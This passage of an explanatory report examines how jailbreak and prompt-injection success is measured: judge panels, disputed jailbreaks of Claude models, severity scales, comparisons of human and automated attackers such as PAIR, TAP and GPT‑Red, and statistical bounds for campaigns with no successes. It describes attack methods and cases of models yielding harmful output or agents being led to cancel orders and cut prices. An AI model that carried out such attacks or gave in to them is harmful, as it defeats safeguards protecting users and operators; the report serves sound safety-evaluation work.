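The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high at the loosest threshold as at the strictest. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold, but the order of the other two models depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 looks weakest once three are needed. Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacking model, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. The strictest row mostly reflects one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called only 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four called between 58% and 67% harmful.

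Without the panel, Franco would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attack worked best on Opus 4.8. In PAIR, an attacking model revises its prompt after each refusal, for up to 96 tries per request. TAP develops several prompts at once, drops the weak ones and allows fewer tries. The panel upheld only 15.5% of the responses that the scoring model had flagged under PAIR, compared with 54.4% under TAP. After the panel's review, the success rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP. These figures imply that the rates would have been about 49% and 16% using the scoring model alone. PAIR covered fewer categories of request, so the two attacks' success rates aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain why so many more of PAIR's flags were wrong. Its larger number of tries may be part of the reason.

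The panel saw only flagged responses, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't recover successes that the scoring model had missed. A second judge also rejects some real successes. In the low-rate example, suppose a second judge reviews the 145 flagged responses and upholds 90% of the real successes and 10% of the false alarms. About 50 responses remain, which happens to be the true number of successes, but 10 of them are false alarms and about 10 real successes are missing.

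Franco hasn't had people check the verdicts on a large scale. In a small sample of responses to Fable 5.1's persuasion attacks that all five judges had called harmful, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Franco considers these real jailbreaks, though someone who read only the opening lines would not have counted them. Similarly, in one of its own tests, Anthropic often counts a response about illegal drugs as harmful because of its procedural detail, even if the response discourages drug use.

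### A second opinion on eleven cases

When Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Fable 5.1, each task was to reproduce an exploit, a working attack on a publicly documented software flaw. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy permits the requests in all 11 sessions. In one session, the work was finding and fixing a flaw. In the other ten, Anthropic judged each request, taken on its own, to be defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model.

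The campaign therefore had 11 successes if the testers' reports are accepted, four if success means obtaining a working exploit, and none if Fable 5.1 had to break Anthropic's policy or produce the exploit alone. Zero is the right count for judging whether the safeguards enforced the policy. Four is the more relevant count for someone worried about real attackers, who can also use a second model. How much Fable 5.1 contributed to those four depends on whether the weaker model could have produced the exploits without it. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

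An attack success rate judged against a developer's policy can also fall because the developer relaxed the policy. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code more freely than it let Fable 5, so the same response could count as a successful attack on the older model and as permitted use of the newer one.

Like Franco's panel, Anthropic reviewed cases that someone else had flagged, so its review could only lower the count. This can distort comparisons between human and automated results. If experts remove doubtful human successes one at a time, but nobody corrects a model's verdicts on thousands of automated attacks, the automated success rate will still include the kind of false positives that were removed from the human rate. Part of the difference between the two rates will then come from how the attacks were judged.

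### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed on X to have "liberated" the model and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

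Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as developing a biological weapon. Its strongest safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges, and they stay on even if a user persuades the model to continue after a refusal. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

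Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view, stating that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. This definition does not depend on how much harm follows. A model's trained refusals are a safeguard, so a judge using Microsoft's definition would record a success for every forbidden output that really came from Fable 5. A judge using Anthropic's definition would record no successes if Anthropic's account of the outputs is right.

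Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

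In the same post, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which is much closer to Microsoft's definition than to what its spokesperson had told SecurityWeek. It then sorts them by seriousness, from minor jailbreaks, which unblock something the classifiers block only as a precaution, to narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic rated the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor. This is better than saying that no jailbreak had occurred, because it records that a safeguard failed and leaves open how much that mattered.

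### Grading severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that an expert has to sift for the few usable parts scores lower.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
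- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

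A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how serious an attack is, how widely it works, or whether other people can use it. One reader might get the library's chatbot to reveal an ending already printed on the book's back cover. Another might find a sentence that makes it reveal the ending of any novel, and post the sentence online. A judge would record one success for each reader's first spoiler. A success rate also can't reflect the added danger when someone publishes a jailbreak, because the model still responds to it in the same way.

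Capability gain is the most contestable axis, because it depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it is less useful for tracking safety over time, because a jailbreak's score can fall simply because other models have become equally dangerous. By the same rule, the Amazon finding would presumably score CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models are right.

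The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, released its own version in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four similar components, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain is again the most important. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

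### Should the developer be the judge?

The developer knows its own policy and can see evidence that nobody else has. For example, Anthropic could check whether Pliny's outputs came from Fable 5 and search its records of recent use for similar cases, which an outsider with screenshots could not do. The developer can also fix the problems it confirms. Outside testers may gain money or attention from a successful attack, so their claims need checking too.

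The main argument against letting the developer decide is that it benefits from a low count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies like to advertise models that withstood outside testing, so admitting a universal jailbreak is against their interests. They add that developers often grade reports by unpublished rubrics, and that a finding one company rates as most severe might barely interest another. Confidentiality agreements can then prevent the tester from disputing the grade in public. Both have experience of reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and writes that companies listen but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are. Barton-Cooper emailed one company, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

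They accept that developers may keep grading reports for now, but want them to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A tester who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside body to grade reports for all developers, much as the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

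Published rubrics and appeals would help with disagreements over severity, but an outside judge would still need the developer's records to settle factual questions, such as which model produced an output. The Trajectory Labs review is easier to assess than the Pliny dispute because Anthropic published the testers' count alongside its reasons for rejecting it, so a reader who thinks the four working exploits should count can include them in the total.

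## Do human testers or automated attackers succeed more often?

Published comparisons disagree. Human testers did better in a 2024 study, automated attackers in April 2025, human testers again in October 2025, and automated attackers in July 2026. In the first three, the more successful side also had an advantage, such as more conversation turns, attempts or attackers. OpenAI hasn't published how much effort either side made in the fourth.

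### Conversations against single messages

In 2024, researchers mostly tested jailbreak defences with automated attacks that had to work in one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of defence against people using an ordinary chat window. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small language model.

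For each request, a tester had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the tester only partly succeeded, a second tester started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Nearly all the testers had attacked at least three leading models before those models were released. Six automated attack programs ran with their default settings. In the last column below, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

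| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 0% (from an earlier paper) |

Human testers succeeded more often than automated attackers against every defence, but they could use several turns while the automated attackers were limited to one. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. Nobody had asked the testers to succeed in one turn, so the other 8% doesn't show how often they would have succeeded under the same limit.

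Some of the remaining differences favoured the programs. Two of the six programs could use the model's weights, which the testers never saw. The judging was also stricter for people, because a tester's jailbreak counted only if a second person and then a GPT-4o classifier approved it. The classifier rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved. An automated jailbreak needed approval from only the classifier and one person.

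The comparison favoured the human testers because far more was spent on their attacks. One request could take up to 90 minutes of skilled work, and Li and colleagues put the cost of human red-teaming at orders of magnitude more than that of automated attacks. They caution against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better.

The CYGNET row is the least reliable because its zeros come from the paper that introduced the defence, and that paper may have used a different set-up. If the zeros are accurate, CYGNET looked like the safest of the four defences against automated attackers, but human testers broke it more often than they broke RR.

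In a separate test, the testers attacked a model trained to forget dangerous biology. They had no technical background in the subject, and 30 minutes per question was too short. Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work on 43 questions. People still beat the six programs combined by about 26 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than against any of the four HarmBench defences. A human success rate therefore depends on who the testers are, including whether they know the subject.

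Programs can hold conversations too, which makes it possible to compare short and long attacks without involving people at all. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, did this at Cisco with automated attacks on 15 commercial models. They sent about 30,000 single prompts, plus nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. These are some of the success rates, mostly as SiliconANGLE (2026) gives them:

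| Model | One turn | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | about 8% |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by 55 points between two tests, neither of which used human attackers. In the three comparisons that Li and colleagues ran themselves, people outscored the combined programs by 20 to 65 points. Because a gap of that size can evidently appear without any difference between people and programs, the 2024 result is weak evidence that people were inherently better attackers.

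Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in long conversations one was the most vulnerable of the 15 models and the other the least. Their single-turn scores would not have shown which was safer in long conversations.

All three of Amazon's Nova models were harder to break in long conversations than with single messages, and Cisco reports that the attack success rate for Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points. Extra turns alone can't explain that, because an attacker with more turns can still open with a message that would have worked by itself, and a success on the first turn would still count. The two sets of attacks must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in the requests, the opening messages or the scoring. Cisco's study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of turns, even though it removes the human factor.

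The target model's settings also affect success rates. Help Net Security reports that the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in long conversations fell by more than 40 points when reasoning was switched on. If human testers faced one configuration and automated attackers faced the other, that difference alone could produce a large gap between their results.

### Persistence on security puzzles

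Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. Their data come from Crucible, a public site of security puzzles run by Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the player must get a language model to reveal a secret string. Players can type into a chat window or write code that sends the messages. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles.

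In the headline rates, each user's work on a puzzle is counted once, however many attempts they made. Users solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they automated any of their work on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand. Across all users, just under 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Automation was rare. Mulla and colleagues write that 5.2% of users employed it, but the figure seems to be a share of user-puzzle pairings. They count 347 cases in which a user automated work on a puzzle, out of roughly 6,600 pairings. The share of users who automated could be higher or lower, depending on how many puzzles each of them automated.

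The site did not record who had used a script, so the researchers inferred this from each user's activity. They split the activity into sessions and classified the sessions with fixed rules, a trained classifier and two language models. The rules labelled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who gave up after three messages would therefore normally count as a manual failure, so to some extent the study compares persistent users with casual ones.

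Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had the same independent 2% chance of success, eight attempts would solve a puzzle about 15% of the time, and 472 would hardly ever fail. The difference in the number of attempts could therefore easily produce a 22-point gap, even if each automated attempt were no more likely to succeed than a manual one. These figures aren't predictions, because real puzzles vary far too much in difficulty, from a 28% success rate per attempt on the easiest to 0.03% on the hardest.

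Users also chose whether to automate. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average visitor, which would raise the automated success rate. But users had more reason to write a script for a hard puzzle, which would lower it. The typical manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the typical automated one took 11.6. This doesn't show that working by hand is faster, because few people would write a script for a puzzle they could solve in a minute and a half.

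Comparing users on the same puzzle removes differences in difficulty. Automated users had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, including two that nobody solved by hand. Some of these comparisons involve only a handful of automated users, but the pattern makes it unlikely that the choice of puzzles explains the result. Differences in users' skill and persistence still could. The study is decent evidence that users who automate solve more puzzles, but we can't tell from this kind of data whether the same users would have solved fewer by hand, given as much time and determination.

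### A crowd against one program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct comparison, with people and a program attacking the same models behind the same defences. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, mainly wanted to show that published defences looked strong because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. They took 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with attacks that adapt to the target. For one defence against prompt injection, the reported success rate was 2% on a static benchmark, but an adaptive program succeeded 96% of the time. Both attacks were automated, and the difference came from replacing a fixed list of attacks with an adaptive attacker.

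They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It overlapped with the automated tests on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. The program was a search in which one language model proposed attacks, another scored them, and the most promising became material for the next round. It had up to 800 queries per scenario and ran once. On those 29 scenarios:

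- The participants together succeeded on all of them, since at least one person broke each scenario.
- The search program succeeded on 69%, or 20 scenarios.
- Only three participants attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The study's often-cited 100% figure compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Nasr and colleagues expect the program would have done much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The comparison with individuals is fairer in terms of numbers, but it includes only three people, and the best one's lead is about two scenarios. Those people also spread their effort unevenly across scenarios, while the program had the same limit on each.

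The crowd is still a relevant opponent for a developer about to release a model to the public, because hundreds of people will try to break the model and one success may be enough. But attackers can also run a program repeatedly, so the comparable automated figure would be the coverage of many runs, which the study doesn't include.

The competition's rules made the task harder for people than for the program, because a participant's attack had to make the agent complete the user's original task as well as the attacker's, while the program's attack needed only the attacker's. For the success counts in the main paper, Nasr and colleagues applied the program's looser criterion to people too. But participants had aimed for the stricter goal and received feedback on it during the competition, so the individual results may understate what they could have done. A smaller difference favoured participants,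 who could appeal to a human judge when the automatic check failed.

The same people look far weaker when success is measured per submission, with rates from 0.0% to 43.7% depending on the model and the challenge. Many participants were beginners, and some may have sent spam with a script. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, so skilled participants kept sending new versions after they had succeeded. Comparing these rates with the program's 69%, which is a share of scenarios, would make automation look far more successful than people.

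The program's success rate also depended on the choice of scenarios. In the wider automated tests, it ranged from 47% to 100% across combinations of model and defence. A different set of 29 scenarios could have moved the rate well above or below 69% and changed how the program ranked against the best individual.

### GPT‑Red and the puzzling 13%

OpenAI's July 2026 figures of 84% for GPT‑Red and 13% for people come from attacks on GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of Gray Swan's prompt injection competition. OpenAI had trained GPT‑Red on different scenarios, so the program had not already practised on the test.

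OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of scenarios, or the attempts, hours or people on either side. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes GPT‑Red as running far more attacks than any team could by hand. That volume may account for some of the 84%, which measures scenario coverage. OpenAI also trained GPT‑Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. It is debatable whether that training belongs in the program's budget, since a developer can spread its cost over every model it tests afterwards, and the years of practice behind human experts' skill aren't counted in the experiment either.

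The human figure is hard to reconcile with the original competition, where participants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 109 attacks in the organisers' replay benchmark that had succeeded against GPT-5.1. The benchmark includes at most nine attacks for each model in each scenario, so twelve scenarios could supply at most 108.

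GPT-5.1 took part only in the second of the competition's two main waves, so its coverage must be higher than 35%, which is 13 out of the 37 scenarios in both waves. If the second wave had about half of those scenarios, coverage would be around 70%. Participants reached this coverage although GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than the other models.

OpenAI's 13% must therefore measure something else. OpenAI may have used only some of the scenarios, changed the judging in its copy, or recruited a separate, smaller group of testers. It might also have replayed old human attacks. The organisers found that a successful attack on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, so a replay would lose some successes but would be unlikely to bring coverage down to 13% if several attacks were available for each scenario.

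The uncertainty affects the size of GPT‑Red's lead much more than its direction. GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, more than six times the 13% reported for human testers. If the human rate were 70%, GPT‑Red would lead by only 14 points, which a difference in the number of attempts could plausibly explain. Without the missing details, the comparison shows that GPT‑Red can break most of these scenarios on GPT-5.1, but it shows little about how GPT‑Red compares with a determined human campaign.

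OpenAI's other tests show that GPT‑Red is a capable attacker, but they don't compare it with human testers. In one test, it practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. In another test, it attacked a coding agent in ten new scenarios and succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which was instructed to attack but not specially trained for it. GPT‑Red also used fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Ten scenarios is a small test, but the comparison suggests that the training made GPT‑Red a better attacker.

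### What each comparison held equal

| Comparison | Result | Held equal | Not held equal, or not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | People 52–88%, programs 0–68% | Harmful requests; the defended model in three of four cases | Turns, working time, access to the model's weights, number of human reviewers |
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | Manual 47.6%, automated 69.5% | Puzzles; automatic check for success | Users' skill and persistence, number of attempts; sometimes the model behind the puzzle |
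| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | People together 100%, best individual 75%, program 69% | Tasks, models and defences | Number of attackers, number of attempts, the goal that people worked towards |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | People 13%, GPT‑Red 84% | Target model and scenarios | Attempts, hours and number of people, none of them published |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 (no human side) | Gemini 3 Pro: one turn 18%, many turns 73% | Target models; automated attacks in both tests | Number of turns, and apparently the attacks or the scoring |

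None of the four human comparisons shows that both sides had the same budget, and it isn't obvious how to define an equal budget. Suppose a reader and a program each get an afternoon to make the library's chatbot name the murderer. The reader might send fifty messages and the program fifty thousand, so equal time favours the program. Limiting both to fifty messages would favour the reader, who can think for as long as necessary between messages. If both had the same amount of money instead, the result would depend on wages and computing prices.

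A better experiment would use the same scenarios, target settings and judge for human testers and automated attackers. Researchers would report success at several budgets, in both attempts and hours. They would also have to decide whether to compare one automated run with one person or many runs with a crowd.

Human and automated results are even harder to compare in ordinary red-teaming than in these studies. Feffer and colleagues found that human testers are usually asked to use their expertise in a particular field to test chat systems through an ordinary interface. Instructions for automated attackers tend to describe harm more generally and cover a wider range of systems, which the attackers access directly through code. A developer's published human and automated results may not even concern the same product.

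### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 study and OpenAI's differ too much to show that programs have overtaken people. The 2024 study tested jailbreaks of a small model and limited programs to a single message. OpenAI's tested prompt injections against GPT-5.1, using a program that could learn from each reply. The two studies published between them also don't fit the trend, since automation led in April 2025 and people led six months later.

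There is better evidence that automated attackers have improved, from comparisons with other automated attackers. The adaptive programs of 2025 broke defences with reported attack success rates near zero, and GPT‑Red did better than an untrained attacker built on a strong model. A test with one of these programs is much more demanding than one with the default settings of 2024.

The results support the fairly modest claim that automated attackers can now find weaknesses that a particular group of people missed, so we can't assume that human testers set the upper limit. They don't support a general ratio between automated and human success, such as "six times as effective".

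They also show that a model can do well against one kind of attacker and badly against the other. Programs reportedly broke CYGNET 0% of the time, while people broke it on 70% of requests. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 withstood people in 87% of scenarios but withstood GPT‑Red in only 16%. Even with the doubts about both comparisons, a developer that had run only the more favourable test would have badly misjudged its model's safety. That is a good reason to run both, though whether to merge the results is a separate question.

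### What people still contribute

All four comparisons gave the attackers a list of goals and a way to check whether they had succeeded, which are the conditions that suit a program best. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says that automation generally works well when an exercise has a clear scope, but that deciding what counts as a failure is often subjective. At the second Generative Red Team event at DEF CON, judges spent the weekend evaluating every report by hand. A success rate on fixed scenarios doesn't measure that work, or the work of noticing problems that weren't on the list.

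Ahmad and colleagues say outside testers are especially useful when a product can do something new, such as run code or call other software. There may be no reliable benchmark yet, and developers may not know enough about the system to say what a good one would measure. Testers try the new feature and report what goes wrong, and the developer can then build automated tests from their findings, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3.

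Automated red teaming also takes human work. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) write that operators spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring tools, and spend more time building these workflows than attacking. They propose an AI agent to address this. All three work at Dreadnode, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the hours a program spends attacking are still only part of the work an automated test requires.

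The case for combining people and programs is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than advocates suggest. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out at scale. In their own data, users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, while those who only automated solved it 76.9% of the time. This doesn't support the claim that mixing is best, but it doesn't show that mixing is worse either, because users may have switched methods when they were stuck.

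It is also unclear whether people are still better at inventing attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT‑Red with finding a novel class of attack, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. But Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy with the same name among those used in the public competition. It appeared in nearly 14,000 human attempts and had the highest success rate of any strategy they catalogued. The two may differ, since the competition's attackers hid their text in material that the agent would read, and OpenAI describes GPT‑Red's version as a direct injection. Even so, the overlap makes it doubtful that GPT‑Red had found an attack that people could not. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT‑Red.

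## What does a campaign with few or no successes show?

If ten readers spend an afternoon trying to make the library's chatbot name the murderer and all of them fail, the measured attack success rate is 0%. The true rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot that names the murderer once in every thousand messages will often not do so in one afternoon. How high the true rate could be depends on how many independent attempts the readers made, which is usually far fewer than the number of messages they sent.

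### The bound for zero successes

As with repeated tries, *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely this becomes, so there is a largest *p* at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce no harmful responses less than one time in twenty. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero.

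A campaign with no successes can be strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. If a model fails on 1% of prompts like AdvBench's, a test with 520 such prompts will find no failures only 0.5% of the time. If the model fails on 0.1%, the test will find none 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

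Some common statistical methods miss this uncertainty. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the rate varies, but if every result is a failure, every resample has a rate of zero. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an automated jailbreak study, one bootstrap interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, while a note gives the exact upper bound as 3.6%. That bound matches 100 trials with 0.025 in place of 0.05, as is usual for a two-sided interval. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that its own bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%.

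### What counts as one trial?

Suppose a human red-team campaign sends 6,500 requests, about as many as Trajectory Labs sent to Claude Fable 5.1, and finds no universal jailbreak. Suppose also that ten testers sent 650 requests each. The upper bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial:

| Unit | Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, all independent | 3 / 6,500 | 0.05% per request |
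| Testers | 1 − 0.05^(1/10) | 26% per tester |
| Requests, adjusted for clustering | 3 / 99 | 3% per request |

The first row assumes that a tester's 650th request is independent of the 649 before it. In practice, testers develop a few ideas and send many variations on each, so their requests tend to fail together. Testers also build a universal jailbreak over many requests, so a single request is an odd unit for counting such jailbreaks. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person to start over with no information from the first.

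The second row is based on that advice. The 26% is an upper bound on the chance that another tester like these ten, sending 650 requests, would find a universal jailbreak.

The third row keeps requests as the unit but discounts them with a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of requests per tester. The within-tester correlation, *ρ*, describes how much more alike two results from the same tester are than two from different testers. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 all of a tester's requests succeed or fail together. With *m* = 650 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 65.9. Dividing 6,500 by 65.9 gives about 99 effective trials, and 3/99 is about 3%.

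The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A better value would have to come from an earlier campaign that had successes, because a campaign with none can't show whether successes cluster. Kaur also warns that putting effective trials into the formula is only a rough shortcut, and recommends modelling the clustering directly, for example with a beta distribution of success chances like the one Feng and colleagues used. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.8% per request instead of 3%.

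The per-tester bound is much less sensitive to the assumption about requests. If requests are independent, a 0.05% chance of success on each of 650 requests gives a tester a 26% chance of at least one success. The beta model gives the same 26% with 0.8% per request, because a few testers would succeed often and most never would. A campaign with equally active, independent testers should therefore report the per-tester bound first.

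Results from fixed prompts cluster too. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were worse than the refusal, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be worked out.

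### A very narrow interval from 464 people

Clustering matters even when there are thousands of successes. For the tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. They don't state how they calculated the interval, but its width gives a good indication. The usual interval for independent trials extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) either side of the rate. With *p* = 4.82%, an interval extending 0.14 percentage points either side corresponds to an *n* of about 90,000.

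The same calculation gives roughly 85,000 for the coding scenarios and 38,000 for computer use. The three figures total about 213,000, not far below the 271,588 attempts in the whole competition, including a pilot round. The researchers therefore almost certainly treated every attempt as independent, although 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

If those shares held in the tool-use scenarios, each of the 50 made nearly 1,600 attempts. A within-person correlation of just 0.01 would widen the interval to about 4.3–5.4%, and a correlation of 0.1 would widen it to about 3.2–6.5%. At a correlation of 0.1, chance could also easily explain the gap between computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%), although the published intervals make computer use look clearly more vulnerable. Attempts also cluster by scenario, so anyone generalising to other tool-using tasks has a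 sample of 18 scenarios, however many attacks people sent.

### Counting effort in hours

Developers often report a campaign's length in hours. If breaks arrive at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *λ* of about 3/*T*. At that rate, the chance of at least one break in the next *T* hours is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A campaign of any length that finds no breaks is therefore compatible with a 95% chance that a second campaign of the same length would find at least one.

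*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one attack that gets answers to all eight target questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. If such jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. Someone who had considered every rate equally likely beforehand would forecast a 50% chance of at least one in the next 1,736 hours of attacks.

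The rate is rarely constant, though. It rises as testers learn the system, share discoveries or read about a new technique, and falls when they run out of ideas. Hours from different people aren't interchangeable either. On an earlier version of the classifiers, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to develop. Seventeen people working 100 hours each would all have time to develop an attack like that, but 170 people working ten hours each might not.

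An alternative is to plot the share of scenarios that remain unbroken as effort grows. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this by counting the strategies tried before the first jailbreak in each scenario and applying the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. At each step, the method calculates the share of still-unbroken scenarios that survive the next strategy, then multiplies it by the shares from earlier steps. It doesn't assume a constant success rate, and it can include scenarios that were still unbroken when the budget ran out. However, it doesn't help when no scenario is broken, because the curve stays at 100% and the usual interval around it has no width.

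The number of hours spent testing may also be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, estimated an interval of 3,241 to 7,417 hours. The researchers divided the testing period into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which participants were active, and chose the block length that best matched hours reported in a survey. They note that people may have overstated their hours.

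### Who was looking, and when did they stop?

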